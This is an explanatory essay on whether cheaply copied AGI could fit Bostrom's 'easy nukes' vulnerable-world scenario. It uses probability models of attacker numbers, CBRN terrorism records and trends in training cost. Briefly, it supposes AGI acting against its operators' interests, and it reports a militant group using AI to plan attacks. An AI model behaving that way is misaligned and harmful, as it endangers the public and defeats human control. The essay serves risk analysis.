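# Cheap replication of AGI and the "easy nukes" risk

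## What "easy nukes" means and how AGI could fit it

"Easy nukes" is a thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to ask what would happen to a civilization that discovered how to make such a bomb. The term has also become shorthand for the wider danger that some technology will let individuals or small groups cause destruction on a scale that only states can manage today.

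Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. AI systems are software, so anyone who has a finished one can copy it at almost no cost. Training a system of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, and some developers publish their systems for anyone to download. If AGI spreads in the same way, many people, including some who want to do harm, could have something like a skilled scientific staff. Whether that would match Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario depends on exactly what he described.

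### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world without this obstacle, where Szilard realizes that sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass would set off a nuclear explosion.

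In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Other physicists are approaching the same idea anyway, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

Suppose next that Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to act, and that the government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It would have to close university departments without giving the real reason, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess it. Some would guess right. One of them might tell a friend to show off, and another might publish because he thought the ban did more harm than good. Spies would carry the secret abroad, or foreign scientists would discover the effect themselves.

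Banning the materials would not work either. No civilization can give up metal. A government could stop glass production and confiscate windowpanes, but broken glass would remain for a long time, and people would hide batteries before police could seize them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and curious people would blow up cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity under strict surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, but the knowledge survives and could be used again once industry recovers.

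Real nuclear weapons have spread slowly by comparison. Nine states have them, and there is no sign that any non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and anti-proliferation work but mostly to luck, because the weapons happened to be hard to make.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) gives a reason to take the glass bomb more seriously, even if it is physically impossible. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale, so the same energy from the grid would cost about $50,000. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The money went into finding a way to release the energy and making the material for it, and nobody could have known in advance how much that would cost.

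Nielsen also considers the argument that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by accident. He thinks the argument has some force, but chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and someone with the right understanding can search the ones most likely to be dangerous. New weapons usually come from this kind of directed search. The thought experiment bears on AI because AGI would make the understanding needed for such a search much easier to get.

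### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

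The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No institution reliably solves global coordination problems when states have vital security interests at stake. People's motives also vary, and while many act for money, power or comfort, a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

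By anarchy he means anarchy among individuals within a society as well as between states. Well-run countries try to prevent murder, but some murders still happen. Civilization can survive that failure rate as long as each murderer can kill only a few people.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that much stronger policing and global governance could stabilize even a vulnerable world. Nielsen suggests a rival "friendly world hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He sees a continuum between the two. In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) proposes asking how vulnerable the world is at a given date instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction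 but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He judges that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability, one class of black ball. In a type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, the few people in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to bring about civilizational devastation. A technology does not qualify if it only makes devastation possible, or if it only makes a lesser disaster extremely likely.

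### Ease against destructiveness

What Bostrom counts as "so easy" depends on the damage: the more a single incident destroys, the less easy it needs to be to cause. He illustrates this trade-off with three cases.

In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at a kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is clearly a type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this case may fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, because although a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous, the great majority of cities might escape. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that kills billions in a single release. This case does qualify, because only one group anywhere has to succeed,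 and Bostrom expects that civilization would then probably last no more than a few years.

The two "moderately easy" cases assume the same level of difficulty. Finding that five people with modest skills could make some weapon in a year would therefore not show which of the two cases the world was in.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, hundreds of people would each destroy a city for their own reasons, without needing to coordinate. The scenario doesn't require one person who can devastate civilization, which would be very hard even if each bomb were simple, because that person would have to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities undetected. The damage therefore depends on how many willing people also have the means.

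The number of successful attacks trades off against the damage per attack, because total damage is the product of the two. Bostrom sets the threshold for civilizational devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Reaching the death threshold would take about 1,200 successful attacks that each killed a million people, or one successful use of an agent that killed two billion. Bostrom writes of hundreds of ruined cities rather than more than a thousand, but the loss of several hundred large cities could well meet the economic threshold first.

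### Mass casualties and civilizational devastation

These bars are very high by historical standards. Bostrom notes that a death toll of 15 per cent of the world's population would be more than double the combined share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. By the estimates he cites, the Great Depression cut world output by at most 15 per cent, and output recovered most of that loss within a few years. He calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper.

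A mass-casualty capability is the much smaller ability to kill thousands of people or more. Almost every terrorist plot that governments have feared falls between that and Bostrom's threshold. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that Japanese police found the Aum Shinrikyo cult had enough sarin to kill more than four million people, by one historian's estimate. The cult's attacks killed dozens. The four million figure assumes perfect distribution, which nobody has come near achieving, and even that many deaths would be about one three-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold.

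Writers on the subject do not always distinguish civilizational devastation from human extinction. Nielsen describes the vulnerable world question as whether there is a cheap and simple "recipe for ruin" that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it, a far higher threshold than Bostrom's 15 per cent. Easy nukes would not meet this threshold on their own, as Nielsen says, though he thinks their use by rogue groups could set off a full exchange between nuclear states.

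The distinction matters because most evidence about AI concerns the lower level at best. If an experiment showed that a chatbot enabled novices to complete a laboratory task relevant to weapons, that would be a good reason to expect more attempts at mass murder, and a government might rightly treat it as an emergency. Establishing a type-1 vulnerability would require separate evidence that one attack could kill on the order of a billion people, that smaller attacks would come in the hundreds, or that a few smaller attacks would lead to a war or a general collapse.

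### How AGI could fit the pattern

Owning a copy of an AGI destroys nothing by itself, and most owners would use it to write software or do their accounts. But AGI could still pose the same kind of risk as the glass bomb in three ways.

AGI could supply the expertise for a weapon. Many people who want to kill on a large scale don't know how, and a tireless expert adviser might teach them some of what they lack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that disturbed people without skills might gain the most from AI that made killing easier, and that biology was by far the area that worried him most. AGI could also help with weapons that experts don't yet understand. Nielsen mainly fears that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually everything, would uncover unknown threats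 ten, a hundred or even more times faster than people have.

AGI could act directly through software, by attacking the computers that power, money and communications depend on. The attacker would need no laboratory, and running the program would be nearly the whole attack. Of the three routes, this is the most like a bomb in how an attacker would use it, though it may not be able to kill on a comparable scale.

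AGI could also be the danger itself, if it is unsafe and acts against the interests of the people who run it. Nielsen counts this as a special case of the vulnerable world argument, with the superintelligence as the recipe for ruin. Amodei separates it from misuse, and his list of concerns, as reported by Gizmodo, puts "autonomy risks" and "misuse for destruction" under different headings. The separation is useful because many more people are careless enough to run an unsafe system than want to cause a catastrophe.

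Proliferation could make all three worse. On unsafe systems, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the spread of a model as dangerous if the model can help with AI research, even if it has no direct use for causing harm. More groups could then work at the frontier of AI, and it would be harder to get them all to agree to pause.

Bostrom did not offer AGI as an example of easy nukes. His real-world candidates for type-1 vulnerabilities come mostly from biotechnology. A note to the paper mentions a race to build superintelligence, but as an example of a type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors face incentives to do things that could devastate civilization. In his example, a leading developer must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a less scrupulous rival. This scenario involves large organizations with ordinary motives. AGI would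 fit the easy-nukes case only if it spread from a few developers to a great many users.

This step depends on what a finished AI system physically is. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and a neural network is for practical purposes a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. In training, computers run the network on huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute, and it is the main expense. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) says that a model with ten times the training compute of OpenAI's later GPT-4 might cost billions of dollars. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training,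 but the user needs suitable hardware and pays again for every answer. The weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's would take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The developer pays for training once, and anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it for next to nothing. Like Szilard's secret, a released model can't be recalled. But the secret fits in a sentence and needs only household materials, whereas the file is useless without computers to run it on. The other large difference is that AGI would have thousands of good everyday uses, while a glass bomb has none. Shopkeepers and hospitals would therefore oppose a ban on AGI, making it harder to suppress, but defenders would have it too.

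Kembery compares AI to an easier bomb to warn regulators. Their rules mostly assume that dangerous AI needs huge, visible data centres, much as real nuclear weapons need visible industrial plants. If small, efficient or freely downloadable models become dangerous, officials may find that AI is more like the easier bomb than the real one.

### The chain of conditions

For AGI to create a type-1 vulnerability through deliberate misuse, six things have to be true together:

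1. Somebody has built a model that is capable enough to matter for mass destruction.
2. Small groups can obtain that model, or train an equal one.
3. They can run it, on hardware they can afford.
4. The model removes the obstacles that still lie between such a group and the harm, including the physical ones.
5. Some of the groups want to do it.
6. Defences fail, both at stopping the attempt and at limiting the damage.

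In Bostrom's story, a single discovery satisfies nearly all of the six conditions. Anyone who knows of it can make the weapon from household materials, so only motive and defence remain in dispute. With AGI, people can dispute each condition separately, and someone who accepts five can still reject the conclusion. Requiring all six also makes the conclusion less likely. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that all six held.

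Such a product should not be very reassuring, because the conditions are correlated. A model good enough to coach a novice through difficult physical work would probably also help him set up the hardware and avoid the police, so multiplying six separately guessed probabilities can give too low a figure. An attacker could also choose from more than one weapon and try in more than one year. However, merely meeting each condition is not enough for a type-1 vulnerability. If three well-funded groups can run the model and one of them is malicious, the world has a serious terrorism problem, but this is an easy-nukes problem only if a single successful attack would be enough to devastate civilization.

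The fourth condition depends partly on whether there is a cheap way to kill a billion people, which is not a question about AI. Nielsen agrees with a possible sceptic's objection that his real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, which superintelligence would merely accelerate. AGI cannot provide a cheap method if none exists, however widely it spreads. If one does exist, ordinary science might find it eventually, and AGI would speed up the discovery. Nielsen adds that the existence of such a method doesn't depend on the laws of physics alone. For instance, whether a given molecule or organism can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets.

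The conditions also depend on the route. An attack through software needs no laboratory and avoids most of the physical obstacles. Harm from unsafe AGI requires no malicious group, so the fifth condition, which keeps the number of dangerous actors small in cases of misuse, doesn't apply.

All the conditions have to hold at the same time, and several of them can change over time. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If only a few companies have a dangerous capability at first, and it takes some years to reach small groups, defenders can use those years to prepare. The value of the delay depends on whether any defence is possible. Bostrom suspects there may be none against nuclear explosions, and in a case like that a delay only postpones when the world becomes permanently vulnerable.

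## How many capable actors it takes to make disaster likely

Bostrom expects hundreds of ruined cities, based on the law of large numbers. He assumes that a randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, so if enough people have the means, some of them will also have the motive. He doesn't estimate how many people would be enough, but a short calculation shows what that number depends on.

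Let N be the number of groups capable of an attack, where a group may be a single person. Let q be the chance that any one of them attempts an attack in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then N × q × s. If the groups act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds in a year is (1 − qs) to the power N, which is very close to exp(−Nqs) when qs is small. (The notation exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, to the power x.) Over T years, the chance of at least one success is

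1 − exp(−NqsT).

Suppose that q is 0.0001, so that one capable group in ten thousand makes an attempt each year, and that s is 0.01, so that one attempt in a hundred works. Neither value is an estimate of anything real. Each group then has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, and ten years look like this:

| Capable groups (N) | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
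|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The groups in the last row are no more violent or skilled than those in the first. With a thousand groups, the world would have an even chance of going almost 700 years without a successful attack, but with a million, one would probably happen within a year.

Both N and s depend on who counts as capable. If N includes everyone with a biology degree, s must be tiny, but s is much higher if N includes only the few teams that already have a laboratory and the right specialists. An estimate that takes N from one definition and s from the other will be badly wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticizes AI developers for usually leaving such assumptions implicit when they assess misuse. It proposes describing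 an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time.

### One success or hundreds

According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause significant devastation. Whether one actor could devastate civilization depends on the weapon.

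With 300,000 capable groups and the same values of q and s, the expected number of successes in ten years is three, and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. If the weapon is a self-spreading agent that kills billions, the chance of civilizational devastation is also 95 per cent. If each success destroys one city, the expected loss is three cities, which would be the worst terrorism in history but far below Bostrom's threshold. An expected loss of 300 cities would require 30 million groups, a hundred times as many.

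In practice, q and s would differ between the two weapons. Almost any adult could make Bostrom's kitchen-sink bomb, and nearly every attempt would work. With five billion capable adults and a yearly q of only one in ten million, attackers would still destroy about 500 cities in the first year. Fewer people would probably use a self-spreading agent, because it would also kill their own families and followers, and most people who hate an enemy want their own side to survive.

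A few groups have wanted nearly everyone dead. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives three examples, none of which had the capability. Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued in writing for using engineered viruses to make humans extinct.

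### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used almost the same mathematics to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states that can both obtain and deliver a weapon that ends civilization with a single use. P is the chance that each of them uses it in a given year, so it corresponds to q × s. The median lifetime of a civilization is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

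Sotos thinks E is about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and that biotechnology could raise it quickly. To estimate how far it could rise, he searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 publications with roughly 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more publications. He treats these authors as a pool of people who might be able to exploit a future discovery, but concedes that far fewer engineer organisms.

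If a discovery raised E to 10,000 and P were one in ten million, the median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the chance of collapse would reach 1 per cent within ten years. If a million people had the means, keeping the risk to 1 per cent a decade would require P to be below one in a billion, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190.

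The weak point is P, because Sotos assumes its values, whereas he has a rough source for E. If all 180,000 frequent authors had been able to end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, civilization would have had only about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the following decade. It did survive, which suggests that very few of them had the means, or that people with such means are much less inclined to use them than this assumes.

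*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) considers actors who differ in how dangerous they are. As long as no actor's yearly chance of ending civilization exceeds about 10 per cent, someone three times as dangerous as the standard actor can count as three actors. A superintelligent AI with a 5 per cent yearly chance would count as 50,000 people at one in a million each. Sotos concludes that software that is superhuman only in narrow fields such as biology is the more urgent problem, because it would give many people the means to end civilization before any superintelligence existed.

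This conversion doesn't work for facts that all the actors share. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no cheap way of killing billions exists, in which case s is zero for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that one does and s is 0.01. The average s is then 0.001, and putting that into the formula for a million groups over ten years gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster. The correct answer is 10 per cent, and adding more groups can't raise it.

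### The record of attempts and deaths

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, at the University of Maryland, keeps a public database of mostly ideological attempts by non-state actors to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its researcher Markus Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including plots that never reached the point of an attack. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, most of them involving chemicals. Only 28 involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every one has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person.

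Binder counts 546 deaths from the attacks, about two per attack, and at least 5,845 injuries. He warns that the real numbers are probably higher, because public sources don't give the number of deaths for 28 of the attacks. Even so, the known death toll of all 284 attacks combined is below the threshold for a single mass-casualty event.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 risk analysis that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes and threats, between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. The only one that killed anyone was the series of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Binder's 28 attacks in 35 years give a similar rate. In the formula, these rates correspond to N × q, the number of attempts a year. A million groups at the illustrative value of q would make a hundred attempts a year, about a hundred times the historical rate.

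It is harder to say how many groups have sought weapons for mass killing. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reported more than 517 cases of pursuit or attempted use since 1990, based on an earlier version of the Maryland data. It described many of them as probable attempts at large-scale destruction. But one organization can account for dozens of cases. Binder attributes the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Probably no more than a handful of groups have both wanted thousands of deaths and put serious resources into such weapons.

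Thirty-five years without a mass-casualty attack of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such an attack were 8 per cent a year, a gap that long would still happen about one time in twenty.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of a catastrophic attack from how the severity of past attacks varies. Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, and chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Assuming one attack a year, they extend the pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and get a yearly chance of about one in 70,000. The same curve gives about one in 35,000 for Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. They call this extrapolation naive. The pattern comes mostly from poisonings and small bombs, and a pandemic kills by a different process, so extending it this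 far is doubtful. They also point out that the estimate relies on past data, so it leaves out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons easier to build.

### Motive and competence

Multiplying N by an average q assumes that ability and motive are unrelated, but capable people may well be less likely to want to attack. Someone who has spent ten years learning virology usually has a career and a lot to lose, and someone planning a massacre may be too disturbed or isolated to finish a long technical project. If capable groups were ten times less likely to attack than the illustrative q implies, the chance that at least one of a million groups succeeds within a decade would fall from near certainty to 63 per cent.

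Peter Bergen gives some evidence against a simple trade-off in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). He and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets. All the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the sample had attended university. More than half of those who attended took scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later studied 335 terrorists of various ideologies and also found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university.

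An engineering degree is little help with microbiology, however, and a sample of people who carried out major attacks leaves out those whose plots failed. Binder's data include the failures, and he finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological work is extremely rare in his data, and the few cases are crimes involving insiders. The best-known insider is Bruce Ivins, a US government bioweapons researcher whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters. Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters killed. Attackers who would be satisfied with dozens of deaths have little reason to attempt anything as difficult as a biological weapon.

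Plenty of terrorists are educated, but very few have had the skills that a biological weapon requires. AI could give those skills to people who already have the motive. By Sotos's method of counting, a thousand newcomers who are each a hundred times more likely to attack than a typical expert add as much risk as 100,000 typical experts. The risk could therefore grow much faster than the number of capable people.

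### Imitation and policing

The formula also assumes that one attack has no effect on the next. Bostrom expects the first attack with easy nukes to lead to more, because everyone would then know that an ordinary person could do it. If each attack inspired half of another one on average, the total number would double. If it inspired 0.9 of another, the total would be ten times as large, and at one or above, the attacks would continue until something else stopped them. Imitation matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time, because a single release of an agent that killed billions might leave little to attack.

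Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 partly tested whether one attack inspires others. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts that many experts predicted other groups would soon follow, while others disagreed. The doubters seem to have been right. In Binder's data, the number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000, and the two later surges came from insurgents fighting in Iraq and Syria. But Aum's attack killed only 13 people, which gave other groups little reason to copy it. An attack that killed 100,000 might attract more imitators.

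A government that had just lost a city, however, would arrest suspects and restrict materials. This would lower N, q and s together, and might keep the number of ruined cities far below the hundreds that the formula predicts. The same measures would come too late against a self-spreading weapon unless failed attempts or smaller attacks prompted them first.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a blog post on Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years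 ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the opposite claim. By its figures, one person could harm perhaps five people with a rock in the Stone Age, 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. These figures are illustrations, not data, and the last one doesn't count against Hanson's view, because building the bomb took a huge government project and dropping it took an air force. Binder's figures fit Hanson's view better, because recorded events declined over the period they cover even though genetic engineering became much cheaper and more widespread.

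Hanson's point is a good reply to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose black ball could be a single discovery. If Szilard had found the glass bomb, a chart of the damage done by small groups would have been flat until somebody used it.

Sandberg's comparison also assumes that the attacker pays for the whole weapon, but someone who copies a finished AI model doesn't pay for its training. If expertise were the most expensive part of a weapon, a capable model that anyone could copy would make that weapon cheaper for everyone at once, although materials and equipment would cost as much as before.

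### If AI raises all three factors

AI could affect N, q and s at the same time. More people would be capable of an attack, each attempt would be more likely to work, and people who expected to succeed would be more willing to try. In the essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorism both more frequent and more deadly. He stresses that the starting point is low, since the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one.

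Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the risk. Doubling all three makes successful attacks eight times as frequent, and raising each tenfold makes them a thousand times as frequent. In the worked example, a thousand groups pose a 1 per cent risk. A tenfold rise in each factor would make a successful attack nearly certain, even with only 10,000 groups.

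There is some evidence that violent groups adopt AI once it is useful to them. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, according to Bergen's CTC Sentinel article. Boko Haram had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained the group in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. If AI keeps making bombs and rifles more effective, some groups may have even less reason to attempt anything harder, so q for the worst weapons could fall while N rises.

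## How fast the cost of training a given capability falls

The number of groups that could use AGI for an attack depends partly on what it costs to obtain. A group that can't get a finished model might train its own, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, gives estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Depending on the rate, small groups would catch up within a couple of years or within a decade.

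### Why the best model costs more while matching an old one costs less

The most capable models have become more expensive to train. The compute used in notable frontier training runs, which produce the leading models of their time, has grown by about 4.5× a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Hardware has improved much more slowly. A dollar buys an estimated 1.3× as much compute each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so much of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that spending on large training runs grew by 26 to 151 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022, and estimates that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million.

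Better methods have not stopped this rise. When a company finds a way to reach a given capability with half the compute, it can keep the saving or spend the same money on a better model. Dario Amodei, quoted in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), says that companies typically spend more after such a discovery because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them. A follower who only wants last year's capability can keep the saving.

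If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of h, a capability that first cost C dollars to train costs C/(g × h)^t after t years. If g is 3 and h is 1.3, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. With the efficiency gains alone, a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 two years later.

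### Chips, algorithms, data and stronger models

Cheaper hardware is the best-measured source of savings, but a slow one. At 1.3× a year, hardware savings would take almost nine years to cut the price of a training run tenfold.

Better algorithms change the design of the network or the way developers train it. The biggest recent change was the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which processes all the words of a passage together. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Another change came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

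Better data lets a network learn more from the same number of operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared several years of improvements to models with several years of improvements to training text. The older text was about 9 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newer collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han say a naive interpretation of their result is that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was better data engineering. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, also thinks forecasters are wrong to call all progress that extra compute can't explain "algorithmic progress".

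A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. This saving of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be distilled from it.

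OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that hardware contributed roughly 6× of this drop, learning algorithms 5×, fitting the software to the chips 2.5×, and data 8×. These factors are guesses from a quickly written essay by a self-described non-expert. Overall, the cost fell by an average of 2.5× a year, or a little under 2× without the hardware gains.

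### How researchers estimate the gains

Most estimates of training efficiency come from records of existing models. A researcher needs each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of its ability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks, the standard tests, soon become too easy to distinguish the best models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, used a statistical model to separate the effect of extra compute from the effect of time. It looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3× a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later stages that turn it into a useful assistant. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The analysis assumes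 that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's post calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of short-lived benchmarks by joining 38 of them into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute F as follows:

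ability = k × log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, in three generations of its Llama family, and they average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is about 6, so each year a developer could reach the same ability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

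The result depends heavily on k. The second Llama generation gives 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the uncertainty across all three runs ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. They excluded distilled models from the main analysis, and including them changed the central estimate only to 5×. This is only weak evidence that distillation isn't the main cause of the gains, because developers often don't disclose whether they used it.

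Another approach is to pick a level of ability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025, using a published index of benchmark scores. Each level of ability gives a line whose slope is a rate of progress. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

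MIRI measures catch-up, or how cheaply a developer can match an existing model. Progress at the frontier is different because a company trying to go beyond every existing model has no stronger model to learn from and doesn't know in advance that its goal is achievable. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for the spread of dangerous abilities, but it can greatly overstate progress if the first model to reach some level used compute wastefully. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that rate over a year would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

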